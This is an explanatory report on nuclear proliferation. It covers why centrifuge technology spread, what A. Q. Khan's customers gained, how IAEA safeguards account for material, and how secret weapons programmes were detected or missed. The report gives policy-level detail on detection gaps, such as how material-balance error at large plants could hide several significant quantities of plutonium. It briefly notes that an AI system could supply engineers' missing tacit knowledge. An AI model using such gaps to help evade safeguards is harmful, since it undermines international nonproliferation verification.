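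He points out that the basic centrifuge has not needed to change, while workshop equipment that was advanced in 1960 is now ordinary. The US government released reports on the basic machine around that time, before it persuaded other Western countries to keep their research secret, so the information had already spread. The historical record supports him. In Kemp's chapter, fourteen of the twenty countries developed centrifuges suitable for making weapons material without foreign assistance. Small teams typically needed one to three years to get a basic machine ready for production, and most of them worked in the 1960s and 1970s with poorer tools than an engineer would have today.

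Tighter rules might not help. Many countries have "catch-all" controls, which ban the sale of even everyday goods if the seller has reason to think they will go into a weapons programme. But these controls only work once someone has discovered the programme and governments have agreed that it is for weapons. A centrifuge plant can also make reactor fuel, so the buyer has a plausible excuse. Kemp concludes that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

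A majority of the countries managed without help, though the count varies a little between accounts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, mentions 21 programmes. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number of countries that managed without help at thirteen.

The more serious problem is that these countries may not resemble the states people worry about. The twenty include the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Japan, Sweden and Australia, which had strong industries or well-established scientific institutions. China, India and Brazil are better evidence for Kemp, because they were much poorer when they began. But even these cases are weak evidence for a claim about nearly every country in the world.

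Specialists also disagree about the cases in the middle. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and turned to illicit purchases instead. Kemp replies that several buyers, including Pakistan and Iran, had their own programmes before they received help and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. The purchases do not prove either side right, since a government may buy because its engineers cannot do the work, because it does not trust them to, or because buying looks quicker.

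Kemp partly agrees with Hymans. In an interview about the study for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that internal weaknesses seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. He expected such weaknesses to matter in only a small subset of future cases. By Hymans's count, however, most states that have tried to build nuclear weapons since 1970 have failed, and he blames poor organisation for the general trend.

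The two arguments are more compatible than this difference suggests. Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s, when weapons projects were becoming slower and less successful. If success became rarer as the barrier fell, the barrier was probably not what decided whether projects succeeded. Kemp is therefore persuasive that export controls are not the main obstacle, but less persuasive that almost any government could manage the work.

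He does not want to abolish controls, because they still make it harder to acquire high-performance centrifuges and help against other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, describes them as a hurdle that forces a state to develop machines at home and spend time fixing problems. The delay can matter even if the state could eventually finish, because a new leader may lose interest or another government may find out about the programme.

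### Where a borrowed technology gets stuck

Montgomery offers a way to combine these explanations. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and lists what can limit its effect at each.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | A new user gains access to the technology | Export controls, monitoring, regulation, sabotage |
| Adoption | The user puts it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, complicated equipment, a weak industrial base, an inexperienced organisation |
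| Integration | The user changes existing systems to make room for it | Poor governance, dependence on foreign suppliers, lack of a strong motive |
| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Norms, confidence-building measures, arms control |

Kemp's history is mostly about access and making individual machines work. The failed programmes Hymans describes often had good access but got stuck later. A state can buy an excellent machine and be unable to maintain it, or learn to run it and then find that the rest of the programme was designed around something else. Montgomery also considers motive. He thinks the lack of a clear reason to continue was an important part of why Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany went little further than looking into nuclear weapons.

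The scheme is more useful for organising explanations than for testing them. It includes so many possible obstacles that an analyst can nearly always find one that fits a failed programme, and Montgomery does not say which usually matter most. However, he chooses a demanding example, the network run by A. Q. Khan. States and smugglers passed on sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, and if outside help ever made proliferation easy, the Khan network's help should have done so.

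### What Khan's customers got

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that makes centrifuges and enriches uranium for power stations. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers and took them to Pakistan, which used centrifuges to make the material for its first bomb. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received blueprints for a nuclear weapon.

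Montgomery notes that Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and that his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also did not explain the original engineers' choices, so anyone who had to change something was guessing. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own for Khan's. Pakistan then took six years to complete a working design, compared with an average of about two years for countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves.

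That comparison comes from Kemp, so Montgomery's account does not independently confirm it. The comparison also requires a guess about how Pakistan would have done alone. The finding is still striking, because Khan is usually remembered as the man who made Pakistan's bomb possible.

Khan's customers inherited Pakistan's difficulties and had others of their own. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained workers and technical knowledge. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, but after it gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Montgomery suggests that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, so poor management may not have been the only reason the equipment was still packed. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was a poor design but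 could not test one based on a new design until 2009.

North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani model and moving quickly to make the parts itself. Centrifuges have probably enlarged its stockpile, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward by much.

Relying on Khan also made his customers easier to find. They were buying similar parts for similar machines, so an intelligence agency that recognised one order knew what to look for in the next. American and British agencies had learned by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and they penetrated the network deeply enough to follow shipments from the factory. In 2003 this let them intercept the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Exposing the network then revealed parts of several countries' programmes at once. Knowledge of the machines also helped in sabotaging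 Iran's enrichment plant, including with the computer worm Stuxnet.

Libya shows how much the agencies depended on this trail. Its programme went undetected for about sixteen years, according to a US commission that reported in 2005. A disproportionate share of what American intelligence knew about the programme concerned purchases, and Kemp writes that the agencies learned little or nothing about what was happening inside the country.

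Montgomery calls the network's overall effect a success for non-proliferation, because it slowed its customers and exposed them. That is too generous a judgement of the whole history. Twenty-eight years passed between Khan's theft and the seizure of the ship, and Pakistan became a nuclear power in that time. Sokolski complains that the United States held back from acting on intelligence about Khan, and acted very late on intelligence about North Korea's enrichment programme. North Korea still has its centrifuges. Kemp raises the possibility that the purchases also encouraged leaders to spend more on their programmes.

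Despite Khan's record, foreign help was sometimes useful. South Africa and Iraq received sound, timely advice from experienced German centrifuge engineers, and Kemp believes this brought forward the date by which each could have had a useful plant. Unlike incomplete drawings and second-hand parts, the engineers could show people how to do things and correct their mistakes.

### What to expect of a new programme

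Hymans would look first at how the people in charge run a programme. If a ruler dismissed experts and set impossible deadlines, Hymans would expect a long delay and quite possibly failure, even with modern equipment. He would also distrust any forecast based only on the number of machines a country has. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted an Iranian bomb by 2000. The predicted date later moved to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Iran has still not built one, which fits his argument, although sabotage, outside pressure and Iran's own hesitation could also have contributed.

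MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests looking for people with practical experience. A new team might build a crude device fairly soon if it took short cuts, but it would have to relearn much of what older weapons laboratories know before it could confidently build something more refined.

Kemp would be more worried about a quiet programme that bought very little abroad. He would expect most governments to be able to make basic centrifuges at home, where export controls couldn't reach them and they would have a good chance of staying hidden. Khan's customers were visible partly because they bought from him, and Kemp warns that closing down black markets could push future programmes towards making their own centrifuges.

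Montgomery expects new programmes to keep looking for short cuts and getting stuck on them. He applies the same reasoning to 3D printing, which could produce some centrifuge parts but requires special powders, suitable machines and considerable skill. Suppliers would also respond with new controls. He thinks artificial intelligence might speed up the design of parts but also help analysts find the sites that produce them, so the net effect would be small. This forecast treats AI mainly as a tool for prototyping and detection. It is least secure for an AI system that could guide inexperienced engineers through their mistakes, because such a system might supply some of the tacit knowledge that Khan's drawings lacked.

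Hymans and Kemp differ most about poorly governed states. Neither would expect technology to hold back a country with strong industry and capable institutions for long. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that most countries able to build nuclear weapons have likewise stopped short, apparently content to know that they could build them if they ever needed to.

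## How do inspectors check that nuclear material is not diverted?

Countries that can enrich uranium but have promised not to build a bomb need a way to convince their neighbours that they are keeping that promise. IAEA safeguards provide one through something like a company audit. A state declares its nuclear material, plant operators keep accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself.

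The IAEA (2022) acknowledges in its *Safeguards Glossary* that these checks cannot give absolute assurance, so it aims for credible assurance instead. It also expects the risk of early detection to deter governments from trying to divert material, though it says nobody can really measure this effect.

### Declarations and accounts

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires them to declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A state first reports this material and describes each facility, including its layout, the material that will pass through it and how the operator will measure that material. Inspectors visit to check that the facility matches the description, and they have the right to return until the operator has removed or disabled the essential equipment.

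A state now has to send the first design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Before the agency changed the rule in 1992, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished.

Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it does not cover mining. The operator divides the plant into areas and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator also takes an inventory. The national authority reports any changes in the inventory to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. The agency also compares countries' reports of shipments and asks both governments about any shipment that one reported sending but the other did not report receiving.

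### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a weapon. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal weapon components.

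| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other separated forms, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that inspectors cannot verify 440 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities.

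A timeliness goal sets how quickly the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium the goal is one month, as the agency reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (described in IAEA 2025). In principle, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to make weapon components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists the assumptions behind this comparison: the state already has the hidden workshops it needs, has practised with dummy components, and has finished the rest of the weapon.

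Few states would be so well prepared, but one that was, and had highly enriched uranium metal, could make the components in 7 to 10 days, well within the month. Inspectors who met their goal might still be too late to prevent a weapon. They have much more time with the low-enriched uranium that most power reactors use, because a state would have to enrich it further.

### Checking the accounts

At most reactors, inspectors can count the nuclear material because it arrives in fuel assemblies that stay intact. Used fuel makes the water of a storage pond glow faintly blue, and inspectors use a viewer that detects this glow to tell real fuel from dummies. They can also measure neutrons and gamma rays without opening a container. For the most precise results, they send small samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

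Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors choose containers at random. The agency's basic formula for how many to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing the loss that the agency is willing to accept, and D is the smallest number of containers that a diverter would have to empty.

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium. Taking a significant quantity would mean emptying at least eight. Inspectors would have to check 51 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, 17 for a 50 per cent chance, and only 6 for a 20 per cent chance. The agency commonly uses all three levels, so it accepts that some inspections would probably miss a loss. A government considering diversion would still risk detection at every visit, without knowing which containers the inspectors would choose.

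If the missing 8 kg were taken equally from all 200 containers, each would be short by only 40 grams. Inspectors could then detect the loss by measuring any one container, but only with an instrument precise enough to show that 4 per cent was missing. They therefore combine many quick checks with a few precise ones.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal joins the parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals are simple loops with unique markings, while others have a battery and an electronic circuit that records every opening. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft, and inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out whether anything is missing.

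### When one per cent is too much

Counting does not work at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas. There, inspectors look at the balance between two stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If measurements were perfect and no material were lost, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The difference can also be negative, which looks like a gain in material. Inspectors have to decide whether the difference is larger than ordinary error would explain.

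For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects an error of about 1 per cent. It expects 0.2 per cent at uranium enrichment plants and 25 per cent at separate waste stores. These values date from the 1970s, and they represent what a well-run plant should achieve. Here is how 1 per cent works out at two imaginary plants of very different sizes, if we apply it to a year's receipts:

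| Plutonium, in kg | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10 | 200 |
| Receipts | 50 | 8,000 |
| Shipments | 45 | 7,900 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 14.8 | 270 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.2 | 30 |
| Typical error (1 per cent of receipts) | 0.5 | 80 |

Both plants have a typical measurement error of 1 per cent. At the small plant, a missing significant quantity would be sixteen times that error, so nobody could mistake it for a bad measurement. At the large plant, the typical error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The plant cannot account for 30 kg, which is nearly four significant quantities but well within that error.

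The agency usually investigates when the difference is more than two or three times the typical error. At two times, the large plant's threshold would be 160 kg. Measurement error alone would push the difference above that about 2.3 per cent of the time. A loss of 8 kg would raise this only to about 2.9 per cent, so the balance would be almost useless for detecting the loss. Lowering the threshold to 80 kg would produce a false alarm in about one balance out of six, and 80 kg would still be far too high. The plant would have to measure twenty times more precisely to get the threshold down to 8 kg.

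Calculating the material balance more often makes sudden losses easier to detect. In one month the large plant would receive about 670 kg, with a typical error of nearly 7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would be more likely to stand out. A loss spread over the whole year would still be hard to detect. Repeating the measurements reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for an instrument that always reads slightly low.

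Inspectors get around the problem by using seals, cameras and process monitoring to look for the removal itself. Plutonium has to leave a plant by some route, and thick walls limit the number of routes. The agency can put radiation detectors at the openings, cameras in the working areas and sensors on the equipment, then compare their records with the operator's account. An undeclared transfer would raise questions even if it involved far less than 80 kg.

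This makes diversion much harder, but it does not fully replace the accounts. If a camera fails, inspectors normally measure the material again, and at a large plant that measurement is subject to the same 1 per cent error. Where material is hard to measure, the agency therefore often uses two independent systems, so that it still has evidence if one fails.

The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence. This is easy to accept for sealed containers and reactor fuel, but at a large plant full of plutonium in solution, high confidence depends on working cameras and sensors and on the operator's cooperation.

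### From single facilities to whole countries

The first safeguards had a much narrower purpose. The agency's 1961 rules covered only small reactors, and over the next seven years it added larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. An agreement usually applied to particular items, such as a reactor one country had sold to another. Inspectors could find out whether fuel was missing from that reactor, or whether someone was using it to make undeclared plutonium. They had no right to inspect a second reactor the buyer had built for itself.

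The Non-Proliferation Treaty required broader safeguards. In 1971 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, approved the model for comprehensive agreements. These formally covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not, but in practice inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. They could detect a diversion from a declared plant but had little chance of finding a secret plant.

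In their history of the system, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line. After that year's discoveries in Iraq, the agency began asking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1993 it started a reform programme that separated the changes it could make under existing agreements from those that needed new legal powers.

Environmental sampling became one of the main tools for finding undeclared nuclear work. Handling nuclear material leaves tiny traces on walls and equipment, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with very clean cotton cloth. Laboratories then search the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure the uranium or plutonium isotopes in each one. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, its operators have to explain even a single highly enriched particle.

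The method is so sensitive that inspectors could contaminate the samples themselves. They therefore work in pairs, with one person touching the cloth and the other handling everything else, and they first take a sample from their own hands and clothes. A particle can show that a certain kind of material was once present, but it is little help in working out how much there was, and it may have arrived on something from elsewhere. The main limitation is that someone has to get close enough to wipe the surface.

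A state that accepts the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, must give inspectors more information, covering its uranium mines, nuclear research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. It must also let them visit more places to check for undeclared activity and take environmental samples there. This begins to address Kemp's worry about home-made centrifuges, because the state must declare any workshop that makes them, and hiding one would be a violation.

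The protocol also has gaps. States must report research on producing and processing nuclear material, but not theoretical work, so a state would not have had to declare the work of Livermore's three physicists, who designed a bomb on paper. The agency also cannot take samples across a wide area to search for an unknown site until the Board has approved the method and inspectors have consulted the state.

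Finding such sites is still the hardest part of inspectors' work. The National Research Council called hidden stocks and secret production the largest challenge for monitoring. The protocol is most useful when the agency already has a reason to look in a particular place. That reason can come from satellite images, trade records, scientific papers or tips from governments.

### The yearly conclusion

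The agency evaluates everything it knows about each state and reports its conclusions to the Board once a year. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can say whether the declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

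A broader conclusion means that the agency looked and found no sign of hidden activity, which is weaker than proof that there was none. The agency can then reduce its routine checks at some facilities, which frees inspectors for other work. But if the conclusion is mistaken, a state with hidden activity would face lighter inspection. The agency limits this risk by reviewing its conclusions every year. In a statement to the Board, the EU counted 75 states with a broader conclusion and 63 more that had accepted the protocol but were still being evaluated.

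The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). That averages about ten days per location, though the time was surely spread unevenly. Grossi also said that about 250,000 significant quantities were under safeguards, as Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* reported.

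The inspection effort has hardly grown. In 2023 inspectors also spent just over 14,000 days in the field, at more than 1,300 locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's summary for 2024 again gives more than 1,300 locations, in 190 states. In a leaflet from the early 2020s, the IAEA complained that funding had not kept pace with demand. Some governments voluntarily contribute money, equipment and experts, and cameras that send data to Vienna save inspectors some trips.

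The number of states for which the agency could draw a conclusion fell from 189 for 2023 to 179 for 2025. Much of the drop is probably due to a stricter policy towards states with very little nuclear material. Since 1974 such states have been able to sign a short protocol that suspends most of the rules. The original version did not require them to list their material or admit inspectors, which the Board recognised as a weakness in 2005. Some states never switched to the revised version, and the IAEA said in 2025 that it could no longer draw conclusions about them. These states are unlikely to have bomb programmes, but the agency had no good way to check.

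### Referral and consent

When inspectors find something they cannot explain, they first ask the state about it. A refusal to answer or to open a building can count against the state, so the agency can raise the alarm without finding a weapon or even missing material. If the problem continues, the agency's Board can vote that the state has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions.

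This procedure can be slow, and it becomes political when the Board votes. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until September 2026. The referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, which adds that Iran had last been reported twenty years before. Infobae reports that Russia and China voted against the referral and then against the agenda for the Council's meeting on it. Either country could veto sanctions.

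Inspectors also depend on the consent of the states they inspect. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. States outside the treaty have no duty to accept comprehensive safeguards, and members can decline the Additional Protocol. Even a comprehensive agreement lets a state withdraw material from routine safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must first agree arrangements with the agency and promise not to use the material in a bomb.

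A government that has accepted inspectors can still keep them out, as Iran has done at most of its sites. Doing so would break its agreement, but the IAEA cannot force its way in. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, a one-page list of priorities, includes staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested".

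## How were secret programmes found, and which were missed?

The first clue to a secret nuclear programme has usually come from outside the IAEA, as radioactive dust, a photograph or information from an insider.

### Dust over the Pacific

The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic bomb test by detecting its radioactive dust. The bomb exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that could catch such dust, and technicians found traces of radioactivity on them with a Geiger counter. This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

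The US government took almost three weeks to be sure. On 9 September Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, could report only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific to President Truman, in a memo that Foreign Policy magazine later featured. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, describes the checks made during those weeks. More planes collected samples, which a private company, Tracerlab, and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed separately. Los Alamos found that most of the radioactivity came from atoms that had split within about the past month. The US Navy found debris in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. After an American warning, Britain sent up its own planes to meet the cloud as it passed north of Scotland. The US Weather Bureau then traced the winds back to an explosion between 27 and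 29 August.

Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. Burr writes that Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they did not know that the United States had such a system. General Eisenhower had ordered the air force to create it in 1947, but routine flights began only in the spring of 1949. If the Soviet Union had tested a year earlier, the Americans might have missed it.

A nuclear test above ground scatters debris across borders, so a state cannot hide all the evidence of it. But by then the state has already built a bomb, and to find a programme earlier, other governments have to detect the plants that make the nuclear material or the preparations for a test.

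### A test site in the desert

Satellites are good at finding large nuclear plants. A reactor that could make ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off as much heat as a small city, according to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the 2005 monitoring study described in the previous section. American satellites spotted North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon early in its construction. In 1986 they photographed steam rising from its cooling tower, which showed that the reactor was running.

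South Africa was under suspicion in the 1970s. It had developed its own way of enriching uranium and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1976. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that one of its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this with its own photographs, and several governments demanded an explanation. South Africa assured President Carter that it had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, and abandoned the site.

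South Africa had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb, and had planned to begin with a trial that used no weapons material. The discovery stopped the trial, but the programme continued, and by the end of the 1980s South Africa had six bombs. These were much harder to see than a test site. The National Academies estimated that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and that outsiders could detect their radiation only from within about 100 metres.

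### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. By then US intelligence suspected that a large building at Yongbyon was a reprocessing plant. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors in North Korea wiped surfaces in the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Plutonium also decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when someone separated it. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times instead of once, and the waste did not match the plutonium it had shown the inspectors. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it had declared.

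The samples could not show how much more plutonium North Korea had than it had declared. To try to find out, the inspectors asked to visit two places where American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but for years afterwards US analysts could say only that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

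### Exiles and spies

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group called it a fuel plant, but analysts later identified it from satellite pictures as an enrichment plant. When inspectors visited in 2003, they found a small pilot plant and a much larger one under construction. Their samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported equipment, and the IAEA later found this largely consistent with the evidence.

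The exiles usually credited with finding Natanz may not deserve all the credit. Evidence of a secret Iranian centrifuge programme had begun to appear publicly in 1995, according to the National Academies, and the United States had cited intelligence about Iran's intentions throughout the 1990s. Many specialists suspect that an intelligence service gave the group its information. Exile groups want to discredit the government they oppose, so their claims need checking. Outsiders could check this one because Natanz was so large.

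Iran's second secret enrichment plant, Fordow, was smaller and inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The plant, which was not yet running, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a weapon.

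In both cases Iran argued that it did not have to declare the plant so early. It had not yet accepted the IAEA's 1992 rule on early notice when it began building Natanz. It accepted the rule in 2003, then said in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not do this unilaterally.

Human sources are particularly important for finding centrifuge plants, which are hard to recognise from above. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once. The National Academies estimated that even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a completely secret programme, and any one of them might talk. In Taiwan, a senior scientist was passing information to the CIA.

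### Listening for explosions

Governments that test nuclear weapons now do so underground, where much less debris escapes than from the Soviet test in 1949. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests therefore provided for a global network of sensors. The treaty has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it have not, but governments built most of the network anyway. More than 300 stations were complete by late 2020, at a cost of about $1.2 billion, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021).

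Seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground, are the main way to detect underground tests. Earthquakes and explosions produce different patterns of waves, so seismologists can usually tell them apart. The network can detect a test of less than a kiloton almost anywhere, unless the state muffles it. Other stations record sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere.

Vibrations do not show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To find out, some of the network's stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, particularly xenon, which can leak out of the ground without reacting with anything on the way. This method is less dependable, because factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, and the gas from a test may not escape.

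The network detected all six of North Korea's tests, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. The smallest was probably below one kiloton. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon from it. No station found xenon from the 2009 test, which was larger. Estimates of a test's yield at an unfamiliar site can still be wrong by a factor of two, so a test estimated at 10 kilotons may have been 5 or 20.

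This is a good record, but North Korea announced its tests and carried them all out in one small area. A single very small test somewhere unexpected would be harder to identify. The network also cannot detect a state that builds weapons without testing them, as South Africa did.

### Surprises

Scientists detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but US intelligence had called mid-1953 the most probable date for it. The CIA repeated that date in a paper on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

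Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong about the date of the first Soviet test by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which the estimates had mentioned as a remote possibility. Measured from the most probable date, the error was nearly four years. History News Network says the test came one to four years early, a range that covers both readings.

Soviet security was extremely tight, and the Americans did not yet know how much Soviet spies had learned from the wartime project. But CIA agents had found detailed evidence that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making a kind of calcium used to produce uranium metal, and the office that wrote the estimates did not take it into account. The historian Vince Houghton blames poor organisation. According to Jackson's summary of his argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, American intelligence on the German bomb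 project succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and nobody had the same control over intelligence on the Soviet Union.

The Vela incident is still unresolved. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the ocean south of Africa, the pattern that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, but aircraft searched for debris and found none. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite. Many people in US intelligence disagreed. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calls the evidence mixed, and treats the incident as the most significant possible exception to an otherwise clean record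 for nuclear test bans.

Investigators in 1979 had one ageing satellite and some much weaker supporting evidence, so a single doubt about the instrument was enough to prolong the argument. In 1949, by contrast, several laboratories had analysed different samples and agreed.

India surprised other governments twice, first in 1974, when US intelligence did not notice the preparations for its first test, although it knew that India could test at any time. British officials had promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and more for a full-scale underground test. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments, records that no warning came.

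On 11 May 1998 India tested again, and the CIA learned about it from India's public announcement. This failure was harder to excuse because the party that had just come to power had promised in its manifesto to make India a nuclear power. In 1995 American satellites had caught preparations at the same site, and American diplomats had used the evidence to persuade India to stop. That may have made the 1998 preparations harder to detect, since it had shown Indian officials what the satellites could see. A review for the CIA also faulted analysts for assuming that the new government would weigh the consequences of a test as Americans would.

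Seismic stations recorded the explosions of 11 May. India said it set off two more on 13 May, each under a kiloton, but foreign seismologists found no sign of them.

### Twelve programmes

The table below starts from the National Academies' 2005 history and adds Syria, whose reactor became known later. "Confirmation" means when outsiders first had direct evidence of a weapons effort or of the secret plant at its centre. A question mark means the date is uncertain or historians disagree about it.

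| Programme | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | Main source | How far it had got when confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1945–46? | September 1949 | Air sampling | Bomb tested |
| China | 1955 | By 1960? | 1962? | Aircraft and satellite photographs | Enrichment plant unfinished |
| Israel | Late 1950s? | 1958–60? | 1960–61 (reactor) | Aerial photographs | Reactor under construction |
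| India | 1964?, restarted 1972 | 1961? | May 1974 | India's own test | Device exploded |
| Taiwan | Late 1960s? | Late 1960s? | 1988 | Informant | Reactor and laboratories, no weapon |
| Libya | 1970s? | 1970s? | 2003 | Purchases, then Libya's disclosure | Most centrifuges still in crates |
| Iraq | 1970s? | Late 1970s | 1991 | Inspectors after the Gulf War | Large plants, very little material made |
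| Pakistan | 1972 | Mid-1970s | By 1979? | Intelligence on purchases and plants | Enrichment plant unfinished |
| South Africa | 1974? | 1970s? | August 1977 (test site) | Soviet satellite | Test site built, too little uranium for a bomb |
| North Korea | About 1980? | Early 1980s | 1992–93 | Satellites, then inspectors' samples | Plutonium separated |
| Iran | Mid-1980s? | By 1995 | 2002–03 | Exile group, then inspectors | Pilot enrichment plant under construction |
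| Syria | About 2001? | 2006? | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Reactor nearly finished |

In nine of the twelve cases, outsiders had confirmed the programme before it had made enough material for a bomb. The National Academies go further, writing that in every known case US intelligence learned of a weapons effort relatively early, well before the state had a nuclear device.

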